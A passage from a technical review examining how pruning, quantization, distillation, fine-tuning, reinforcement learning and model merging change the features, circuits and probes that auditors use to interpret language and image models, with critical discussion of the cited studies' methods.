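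Gemma 3 1B provides a second case in which the total error hides changes in features. After Wanda removed half of the weights, the model's official SAE failed to reconstruct 2.4% of the variance, up from 1.1%, but only 30.6% of the features still had a match. The pruned model could hardly predict text, with a perplexity of 34,020, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a model still works as it did before pruning. This weakens the conclusion Borobia and colleagues draw from the low error, that developers can keep using existing SAEs on models pruned this heavily.

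In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original SAEs worked almost as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained on them. Removing a quarter of the SAE's own weights reduced performance only slightly further. They tested more than reconstruction, including whether features isolate single concepts, but only on pruned models. The same caution therefore applies, because a feature could score well and still respond to different text than it did before pruning.

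### Rare features and what the model uses

Borobia and colleagues found that rare features survived pruning more often than frequent ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in the pruned model, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The pattern was similar in all three models and with both pruning methods. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because these rely on weights that many other features share.

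Their method might exaggerate this effect. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same unpruned model matched on fewer than 4% of their features. The much higher match rates between original and pruned models come from SAEs that apparently started from the same seed. A rare feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs and match for that reason alone. This would explain why 65% of the rarest features in Gemma 3 still had a match after Wanda removed half the weights and ruined the model. Duan used a frozen SAE, which avoids this problem, and also found that frequent features were more fragile. They probably are, but the difference may be smaller than reported.

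Whether a feature survived pruning also didn't predict how much it affected the model's output. Borobia and colleagues switched off features one at a time and compared the 100 that best survived pruning with the 100 that survived worst. The average change in the output differed by at most 1.2% between the groups. An auditor therefore can't assume that the features lost to pruning were unimportant.

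However, this test may have been too crude to find a difference. The researchers switched off each feature by replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. Their SAEs failed to reconstruct 36–41% of the variance in the unpruned models. If they compared the resulting output with the untouched model's, as their description suggests, most of the measured change came from the poor reconstruction and was the same for every feature. Subtracting the effect of the reconstruction alone would give a fairer comparison.

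A quantized model can keep rare features and still lose rare knowledge. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 quantized models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, but most lost far less of their ability to include the words in sentences. One model, Granite-4.0-H-1B, no longer recognised "dirge" as a word when asked to define it, but still wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Models with more than 3 billion parameters mostly kept their definitions, and a common 4-bit format did little harm to any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

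Perplexity again did not measure the extent of the damage. It rose by similar amounts in two models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Singh and colleagues also discuss work on models with 8–9 billion parameters, in which compression harmed facts about popular subjects more than facts about obscure ones. Whether rare things survive therefore depends on the size of the model, the amount of compression and what counts as rare.

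### Neurons after quantization

The effects of quantization can also be checked in individual neurons, without an SAE. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters. A dead neuron is one whose activation stays near zero on every input. Quantization barely changed the number of dead neurons. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for instance, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

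Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons that contributed most to the models' answers to yes-or-no questions. At 4 bits, this number rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 but fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. The number of neuron pairs with nearly identical activity fell by 14% in Phi-2 and rose by 8% in Llama-2-7B. Singh and Sajjad saw no change drastic enough to discourage quantization. But a count can stay the same while the neurons change, so an auditor who has identified particular neurons still needs to check whether those neurons contribute most to the answers after quantization.

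To study factual recall, Zhou and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that responded most strongly to the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and compared them with those in the quantized versions. At 4 bits, the sets overlapped well, even on facts that the quantized model got wrong. At 2 bits, only about a tenth of all the neurons in either set appeared in both. More than 30% of the inputs that decide whether a neuron is active had also changed sign.

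They then copied an activation from the original model into the quantized one to test whether the rest of the quantized model still worked. At 4 bits, restoring the activation at the end of the subject's name in an early layer often brought back the right answer, so the later layers could still use it. At 2 bits, this didn't help. So an explanation of how the original model recalls a fact probably also applies, with more noise, to the 4-bit version, but not to the 2-bit version. These results cover only GPTQ and one kind of task, and the SAE results suggest that 4-bit round-to-nearest does more damage.

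### Self-explanations

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested whether quantization makes a model's explanations of its answers less faithful, meaning less accurate about what influenced the answer. They used six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and three families of quantization methods, at 4 and 8 bits. In one test, they biased the examples in the prompt towards a particular answer and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't reflect that bias.

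Quantization reduced the faithfulness of explanations in ordinary prose by an average of 3.9%. The average fall was 1.5% for counterfactuals, in which the model edits an input so that its own answer should change. But on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B gave faithful explanations only 41.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original. Other 4-bit versions of the same model scored 91% and 93%. Across all 28 quantized versions tested on this task, the average fall was 3.0 percentage points, or 1.4 without the version that scored 41.8%. The typical loss is therefore small, but an auditor has to test the exact version that people will use.

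Larger models were more robust. All five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-72B scored within a point of the original on this task. But 48 participants rated the explanations of quantized models up to 8.5% lower for trustworthiness and coherence. Ratings from the language models that Wang and colleagues used as judges didn't match the human ratings, so a developer who relied on automatic grading could miss the decline.

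### How the learning rate affects later compression

How much quantization degrades a model depends partly on how the model was trained. The learning rate sets the size of each update during training, and developers usually lower it towards the end. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the degradation from 4-bit quantization stayed fairly constant over roughly 10 trillion tokens of training at a constant learning rate. It rose sharply once the developers began to lower the rate, while the full-precision model kept improving.

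Earlier work had attributed quantization error to the amount of training data. To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. All of them had similar quantization error after the learning rate fell. Models with a higher peak learning rate had lower quantization error, even when their full-precision loss was about the same. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error, but by less. The researchers also tried keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights of several checkpoints. At 3 bits, the averaged model did better than every version trained with a falling learning rate.

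Their explanation involves the curvature of the loss. Near the end of training, a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. If the rounding errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected increase is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H).$$

The trace of $H$ stayed low while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, much as the quantization error did. GPTQ's errors aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide, and the experiments don't prove that curvature is the cause.

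They also measured loss and accuracy, not features, and a training recipe that protects the loss might not protect the features. At higher learning rates, quantization moved the weights further, but the loss rose less because it was flatter around the original weights. The activations could therefore change as much as they do at lower learning rates, or more. To test this, researchers could train models at several learning rates, fit an SAE to each, and repeat Duan's comparison after quantization.

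## What distillation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to circuits and features

Unlike compression, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are meant to change it, so they must also change the model's internals. An auditor needs to know whether the new behaviour uses the old components, and whether those components are still easy to isolate.

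### How to measure the clarity of a circuit

A circuit is clear if a few components are enough to reproduce a behaviour and the behaviour fails without them. To find out how few are enough, researchers fix a target loss $\epsilon$ and look for the smallest set of components that reaches it:

$$\text{circuit size}=\min\{\,|C| : L(C)\le\epsilon\,\}.$$

Here $L(C)$ is the loss on the task when researchers keep the components in $C$ and freeze every other component at its average activation. They then freeze $C$ in the same way and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model can still do the task, it has another way of doing it that doesn't depend on $C$, so the circuit is an incomplete explanation, however small it is.

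In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) show how clear circuits can become when researchers train for clarity. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only one activation in four at each point where a component reads or writes, so weight sparsity may not be the only reason the circuits were clearer.

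They then tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. They measured circuit size by counting edges, meaning individual nonzero weights. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Freezing the circuit severely damaged performance.

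The circuit for closing a string has only nine edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average. Long lists did cause nesting errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

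The sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Even then, they needed about a day to work through each of three circuits by hand. The 16-fold reduction therefore shows what deliberate training can do in a small model, but it gives no reason to expect a similar reduction as a side effect of other training.

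### What a student keeps from its teacher

A distilled student must learn its own way of producing its teacher's outputs. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT2. The main task was to continue a number sequence mixed with other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Performance was measured by the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model thinks the right number is than the last number in the prompt. The teacher scored 6.12, or about 450 to 1, and the student scored 3.75, or about 43 to 1.

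For each model, they removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. The resulting circuit kept 81% of the logit difference in the teacher and 80% in the student. Removing the circuit instead lowered it to −0.28 and −0.31, so neither model could still do the task. By these tests the two circuits are equally good explanations, although the common 20% threshold makes similar scores likely. The models differ much more in how far they depend on single attention heads:

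| What the head does | Teacher: change when removed | Student: change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | −28% | no such head |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Works out the next number | −35% | −78% |

One of the student's multi-layer perceptrons also did the work of two of the teacher's. The student dropped another that had made the teacher more likely to repeat the last number, so losing it probably helped. Haskins and Adams found similar patterns in BERT and DistilBERT, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Minitron, a student half its size. Removing a component did on average 4.0 times as much damage in DistilGPT2 as in GPT-2, and 2.6 to 2.7 times as much in the other two students as in their teachers.

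Some of this increase has little to do with distillation, because all three students have half as many layers as their teachers. If half as many components do the same work, each one matters about twice as much. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to compare each student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

A large model often has backup heads that take over when researchers remove one, so a component can matter a lot and still fail the 20% test. The student depends more on single heads and has fewer backups, so an auditor who removes a head can see more accurately what it does. This makes the student easier to explain but also easier to break. An auditor who applied the teacher's circuit diagram to the student would look for at least one head that isn't there.

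Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how closely a student's computation follows its teacher's. They match each teacher component $t$ with the most similar student component $s$ and average over the pairs:

$$A=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\bigl(1-|I_t-I_s|\bigr).$$

$M$ is the set of component pairs, and $S$ is the similarity of the activations in a pair. The influence $I$ is the damage from removing a component, divided by the largest such damage in the same model. On the number task, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.945, the BERT pair 0.887 and the Llama pair 0.978. Similar performance did not guarantee a high score. The BERT models were closer to each other in logit difference than the GPT-2 models were, but they scored lower.

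However, the score can miss the main change in the table, which is the student's much greater dependence on the last three heads. If the heads in the table were the most influential ones, dividing by the largest effect would give those three heads influences of 0.80, 1 and 0.84 in the teacher and 1, 0.83 and 0.88 in the student, almost hiding the difference. Pairs of components that do nothing in either model also raise the average if their activations are similar. Haskins and Adams sensibly recommend reporting the damage from removing components alongside the score.

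Another experiment shows that distillation can improve a skill without improving the known circuit for it. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) compares ordinary distillation with a method that also trains chosen attention heads in the student to imitate matching heads in the teacher. The task was to remember which object is in which box. The teacher was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. The researchers tested each student as a whole and then with only the heads of the known circuit active.

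| Student | Training | Accuracy: whole model | Accuracy: circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1B | Ordinary distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1B | Matching the teacher's heads | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 3B | None | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 3B | Ordinary distillation | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 3B | Matching the teacher's heads | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Ordinary distillation raised the whole model's accuracy by six or seven points but the circuit's by only one, so most of the new skill must depend on heads outside the circuit. A new search might find a larger circuit that accounts for the improvement. In that respect the result resembles the failure of a frozen probe. When Wadhwa and colleagues restricted ordinary distillation of the 3B student to the circuit's heads, the circuit alone reached an accuracy of 0.75. A developer can therefore keep more of the new skill in known components by choosing which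 weights to update. Matching the heads did better, but it requires a known circuit and access to the teacher's internals.

### Whether an image model looks in the right place

*Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) tested whether a distilled image classifier bases its predictions on the right part of a picture. Czufarow and Babin distilled ResNet-152 into the smaller ResNet-34. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the regions that most influenced a prediction, and a guided version that works at the level of pixels, to measure how much of the heat fell on the labelled object.

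The result depended on how much weight the training gave to the teacher's probabilities rather than the true labels. At a weight of 10%, the share of coarse heat on the object rose by 4.0% relative to the original student, and accuracy rose slightly. At 90%, accuracy fell by 2.3% and the share of pixel-level heat on the object fell by 20.5%. The pixel-level share fell in every setting tested, by at least about 8%. A small vision transformer that learned from other teachers improved at both the coarse and pixel levels.

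Czufarow and Babin conclude that distillation passes on the location of a model's attention better than its fine structure. But they score each heat map against the outline of the object, not the teacher's heat map, so a student could raise its score by attending to a different part of the object than its teacher does. The results do show that distillation can change a student's explanations at one resolution and not another, so auditors have good reason to check both.

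An earlier paper, *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (Han and colleagues, 2023), is more favourable to distillation. Using Network Dissection, it found that distilled image classifiers have more neurons that match labelled concepts. It attributes the gain to the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about which classes are similar. Both studies can be right, since a network may have more neurons that respond to recognisable concepts and still rely on less precise parts of the image.

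### Fine-tuning reuses much of what is there

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so there is less need to build new circuits. Tsatsos describes two studies from 2024 that support this. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning added little on top of existing capabilities. Prakash and colleagues traced how a model keeps track of which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components did this in the fine-tuned version, but more strongly.

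Refusal is a harder case, because developers add much of it after pretraining. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to measure how much each component promotes or suppresses refusal.

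In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest component after ordinary SFT was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After training on reasoning, a multi-layer perceptron in layer 31 promoted refusal with an effect of +0.90, and the head's effect shrank to −0.20. In Gemma-2-9B, SFT and ORPO spread the effect on refusal almost evenly across the components tested, while training on reasoning concentrated it in a few multi-layer perceptrons. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training on reasoning.

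The choice of method also affected how easily an examiner could tell which components matter. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts and ranked Gemma's components again, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 after training on reasoning, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. If many components contribute about equally, small differences between prompts can reorder them. Steering one of the more influential heads in the SFT version hardly reduced the success of attacks, perhaps because other heads compensated. Qwen3-8B's rankings, however, were fairly stable under every method.

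The two kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety data. Some of ORPO's effect may therefore come from the lack of ordinary prompts. The comparison between the two kinds of SFT is better controlled, since they used the same prompts and differ mainly in whether the answers include reasoning.

### Whether a base model's SAE works on the chat model

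If fine-tuning preserves most features, an SAE trained on a base model should also work on its chat version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) tested this in the usual way, by replacing a middle layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model.

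The base SAE remains useful, but these percentages make it look closer to the chat SAE than it is. A score of zero corresponds to setting the whole layer to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so any reasonable reconstruction scores well. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat SAE by 0.08. In the chat model's activations, the base SAE explained 61% of the variance and the chat SAE explained 69%.

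On Gemma v1 2B, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. Kissane and colleagues link this failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights. Even in the successful cases, they had to exclude a small share of activations with extreme values, such as those at the start-of-text token, because errors there spread to the rest of the computation.

As with compressed models, good reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same text. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues studied later Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in *Feature Drift* (2026). According to Tsatsos, they found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse, and that the base features stayed relevant but responded in different patterns. If a feature labeled "legal advice" starts to respond to every polite refusal, the label is misleading even though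 the feature's direction hasn't changed.

How much changes depends on the training data. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of math problems mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed features shared with the base model and suppressed others that only the base model used.

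### Reinforcement learning changes less than fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning seems to change a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. They count preference methods such as ORPO as reinforcement learning, although ORPO learns from a fixed set of answers.

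"Unchanged" here partly means "changed by too little to record". The models store weights in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of one millionth, a weight typically moves by about a millionth per step, so the stored value changes only after around 60 steps in the same direction. At a learning rate 50 times higher, it changes after one or two steps.

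A sparse update can still alter circuits. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread across almost every matrix and could affect nearly every direction in it. If 14% of weights change, a neuron with 4,096 inputs has about 570 altered connections. Auditors therefore need to examine features and activations as well as weights.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, made that comparison on the same 47,000 mathematical problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and, separately, with reinforcement learning. They then used a crosscoder, a version of an SAE that learns one set of features for two models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If $d_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{tuned}}$ are a feature's two directions, the share

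$$r=\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and near 1 for one that only the tuned model uses. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. But SFT produced many features above 0.8 and also a noticeable number near 0, which the tuned model had apparently abandoned. Reinforcement learning produced few of either.

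A difference in how much the models learned doesn't explain this. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 40.0% to 69.2% after SFT and to 71.4% after reinforcement learning. But its score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. The features that SFT displaced may have supported abilities such as common sense.

The two kinds of training differed in more than the method, because the SFT model learned from solutions written by a larger model and its learning rate was 50 times higher. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues used the same problems and similar settings for both methods and also found larger weight changes under SFT, so the learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. The source of the text may matter more. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT also makes sparse updates when it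 trains on the model's own outputs with the bad ones filtered out. A model presumably needs smaller changes to learn from text it was already likely to write. If so, an auditor should ask where the training text came from as well as which algorithm the developer used.

The crosscoder may also exaggerate how many features are new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that the usual training penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. In a simplified case, suppose a feature has true strength $a$ in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $u$. The crosscoder minimises

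$$(a-u)^2+\beta u,$$

which gives $u=a-\beta/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\beta/2$. With $\beta=2$, a feature of strength 3 in the tuned model and 0.9 in the base model gets reconstructed strengths of 2 and 0. Its share $r$ is then 1, although the base model clearly has the feature. Shi, Han and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, so some of the "new" features after SFT may be old ones that became stronger. The contrast with reinforcement learning would remain, but as a difference in how much features changed.

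### What reinforcement learning does change

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided having to match features by training one SAE on activations from the base model and all the later checkpoints. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest change was more than four times as big in layer 27, near the output, as in layer 6. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned presentation, such as paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the marks around a formula.

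This explains much of the model's apparent progress. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When Du, Tang and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without further training, the share rose to 19.2%. These results give an auditor a very clear account of what the training stage did, at least for this small model and short run.

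The two feature studies disagree about when the changes happen. Du, Tang and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps. Shi, Han and colleagues report that under reinforcement learning, the 50 most distinctive features kept changing almost until the end. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that the same feature number may not refer to the same feature in different crosscoders. Du, Tang and colleagues used a single shared SAE, so their evidence on timing is more reliable.

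The contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation is largest in the activations. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos compared four base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, the activations of the base and trained versions had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. For the distilled reasoning models, the average was between 0.79 and 0.96, although probes trained on the base models still worked on them.

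A high cosine can be misleading, because much of an activation may be the same for every input. Suppose each activation consists of a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the input. If training replaced the second part with an unrelated one, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) provides a real example. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of logical inference, its layer 22 activations had a cosine of 0.960 with the originals, but the feature activations from a fixed SAE had a cosine of only 0.557.

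With a cosine of 0.9998, the part that depends on the input in the same example would need a cosine of 0.995 with its old version, which leaves much less room for hidden change. Tsatsos also found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had a cosine of at least 0.999 after reinforcement learning. These models had changed very little on those prompts. He therefore draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed can't establish whether the probe still works after larger changes.

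### Whether small runs predict frontier training

Most of this evidence comes from short training runs on mathematics in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Developers of the most capable models train for longer on many more kinds of task, and rarely publish checkpoints from before and after that training.

The largest case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its V3 base model for more than 8,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of its weights were unchanged, well within the range for small models. This is the best evidence that sparse updates continue at scale, but it concerns only weights and doesn't show how far the features or circuits moved.

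Other results suggest that longer or different training changes a model more. When Du, Tang and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model reasoned somewhat better, although most of its progress still came from presentation. Reinforcement learning can also disturb an auditor's tools, even in a small model. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a frozen probe through reinforcement learning on code in a 7-billion-parameter model, and the probe lost 15 points of accuracy.

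Extrapolating from the small runs also means guessing how changes accumulate. In Tsatsos's test, the activations moved by 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. If successive updates move them in unrelated directions, 100 times as much training would move them about ten times as far, and their cosine similarity to the originals would still be about 0.98 or higher. If the updates keep moving them in the same direction, they would move 100 times as far and might hardly resemble the originals. The published runs are too short to show which case is closer.

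The small runs help explain why reinforcement learning changes a model less, but they are less useful for predicting how much it will change a frontier model. At any scale, training a model on its own outputs should change it less than training it on another model's text, at least per step. But developers also train other models on the outputs of models trained by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into smaller models. Those student models then undergo the kind of training that changes a model more, even if reinforcement learning left their teacher's features mostly in place.

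## What model merging does to a model's internals

Distillation, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model by training it, whereas merging changes it by arithmetic. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a base model and $\theta_i$ those of a version fine-tuned on task $i$. Researchers call the difference $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ a task vector. The merged weights are

$$\theta_m=\theta_0+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\tau_i,$$

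where $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each task vector to add. With two models, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\frac12$ gives their plain average. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), this works because models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in one region of low loss, so a mixture of their weights is usually still a working model. Merged models have reached top positions on public leaderboards, so auditors can expect to meet them.

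### Adding up the shifts

Let $h(\theta)$ be the activation that a prompt produces at some layer and token. If the task vectors are small,

$$h(\theta_m)\approx h(\theta_0)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,J\tau_i,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights at the base model. Each $J\tau_i$ is roughly the shift that fine-tuned model $i$ shows on its own. The merged model's shift is therefore roughly the weighted sum of the separate shifts.

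Suppose activations have two coordinates and a probe for harmful prompts uses only the first. In the base model, harmful prompts average (2, 0) and safe ones (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so the probe's AUC is 0.92. Model A moves the harmful prompts by (0, 3), which leaves their scores unchanged. Model B moves them by (−1, 0), which lowers their scores by 1. Neither moves the safe prompts. Averaging A and B moves the harmful prompts by (−0.5, 1.5), and the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.86. Adding both task vectors at full strength lowers it to 0.76, the same as in model B alone. An auditor who tested the probe only on model A would expect no loss. A probe refit on the averaged model could also use the shift from A, and its AUC would be 0.93.

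The approximation fails when the task vectors are large enough to change the derivatives. The next terms in the expansion include one proportional to $\lambda_A\lambda_B$, which depends on both task vectors and so doesn't appear in either fine-tuned model.

In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) studied image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. They used derivatives to forecast how one fine-tuned model's outputs would change when they added a fifth of another model's task vector. The cosine between the forecast and the real change averaged 0.12 when they took the derivatives at the base model, and 0.95 when they took them at the model that received the task vector. Most of this difference arose within the first 50 steps of fine-tuning, when the weights had covered about a fifth of their final distance.

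Even the better forecast was less accurate over the longer distance to a complete merge, where its cosine was 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the merging method. Taking derivatives at two points along the way raised the cosine to at least 0.96. In pilot tests on small language models with LoRA, derivatives at the base model gave cosines from 0.11 to 0.68. These tests measured outputs, not activations at inner layers, but they give an auditor good reason to run a probe on the merged model instead of predicting the probe's score from the base model.

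### Folding in one adapter

Folding a single LoRA adapter into its base model raises none of these problems. If the adapter adds the low-rank matrix $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, then

$$(W+BA)\,x=Wx+B(Ax).$$

The folded model (left side) and the base model with the adapter running alongside it (right side) differ only in rounding.

Duan used this as a numerical check in the benchmark of frozen probes. The median difference in AUC between matched cells with the adapter running separately and folded in was 0.0000. The sets of cells with a big drop overlapped by 98%, as did the sets of unusable probes. Fine-tuning, rather than folding, had therefore damaged the probes. An auditor who has tested a probe with the adapter running separately doesn't need to repeat the whole test after folding. Duan didn't test folding an adapter into 4-bit weights, which would require rounding the weights again.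 None of the merged versions combined adapters, so the result can't be extended to merging several models.

### Shifted representations

When developers combine several models, one task vector can overwrite what another contributed. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, call this destructive interference. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, looked for its effects in the activations of image classifiers. They merged eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different task, and kept each task's original classifier head, the final layer that turns activations into class scores. For each task, they compared the merged model's last activations before the head, $z^{m}$, with those of the model fine-tuned on that task, $z^{t}$:

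$$\text{bias}_t=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert z^{m}_n-z^{t}_n\rVert_1,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $k$ the number of coordinates. They found a clear gap in every task, merging method and model size they tried. Methods with a smaller gap also had higher accuracy. The separate models averaged 90.5%, compared with 65.8% for plain averaging and 69.1% for task arithmetic, which adds all the task vectors with one tuned weight.

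A large distance could mean that the information has moved, become entangled or disappeared. Yang, Shen and colleagues trained a small correction for each task to reproduce the fine-tuned model's activation from the merged model's activation alone. This raised task arithmetic's accuracy from 69.1% to 80.9%. Since the correction had no other input, the information behind the extra correct answers must still have been in the merged activations. However, they fitted it on unlabelled images from the test set, so the gain might be smaller on new images. *SurgeryV2* (2024) extends the correction from the last layer to every layer.

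In *MOMA*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that merging mostly rotates a model's activations. The old classifier heads, which are like frozen probes, did badly on the merged activations. Accuracy was much higher when they instead assigned each input to the class whose labelled examples were nearest on average, even with five examples per class on text tasks. Fitting a rotation from the merged activations to the fine-tuned ones, while keeping the old heads, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 72.3% on text and from 69.1% to 76.4% on images.

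These gains support the claim better for text than for images. The rotation recovered two thirds of the accuracy lost on text but only a third of that lost on images. The full method reached 88.2% on images, but it also removes part of the combined task vector, so it changes the merged model as well as how the heads read it. Allowing any linear map instead of a rotation helped only slightly more. Some of the remaining information may therefore be entangled or lost at the last layer, although a better-fitted map might recover more.

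### Collapse that output measures miss

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured directly how far the shifts fail to add up in language models. Zhu trained LoRA adapters for six tasks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, merged them in pairs, and ran each prompt through four models: the base, the merged model, and the base with each task vector added alone at the same strength as in the merge. The non-additive part of an activation is

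$$I=h_{AB}-h_A-h_B+h_0,$$

which is zero if the shifts add exactly. In the layers where Zhu removed it, this part was between 1.5% and 14% of the activation's length. That sounds small, but it amounted to as much as 0.6 of the typical spread between prompts, and a probe depends on differences between prompts.

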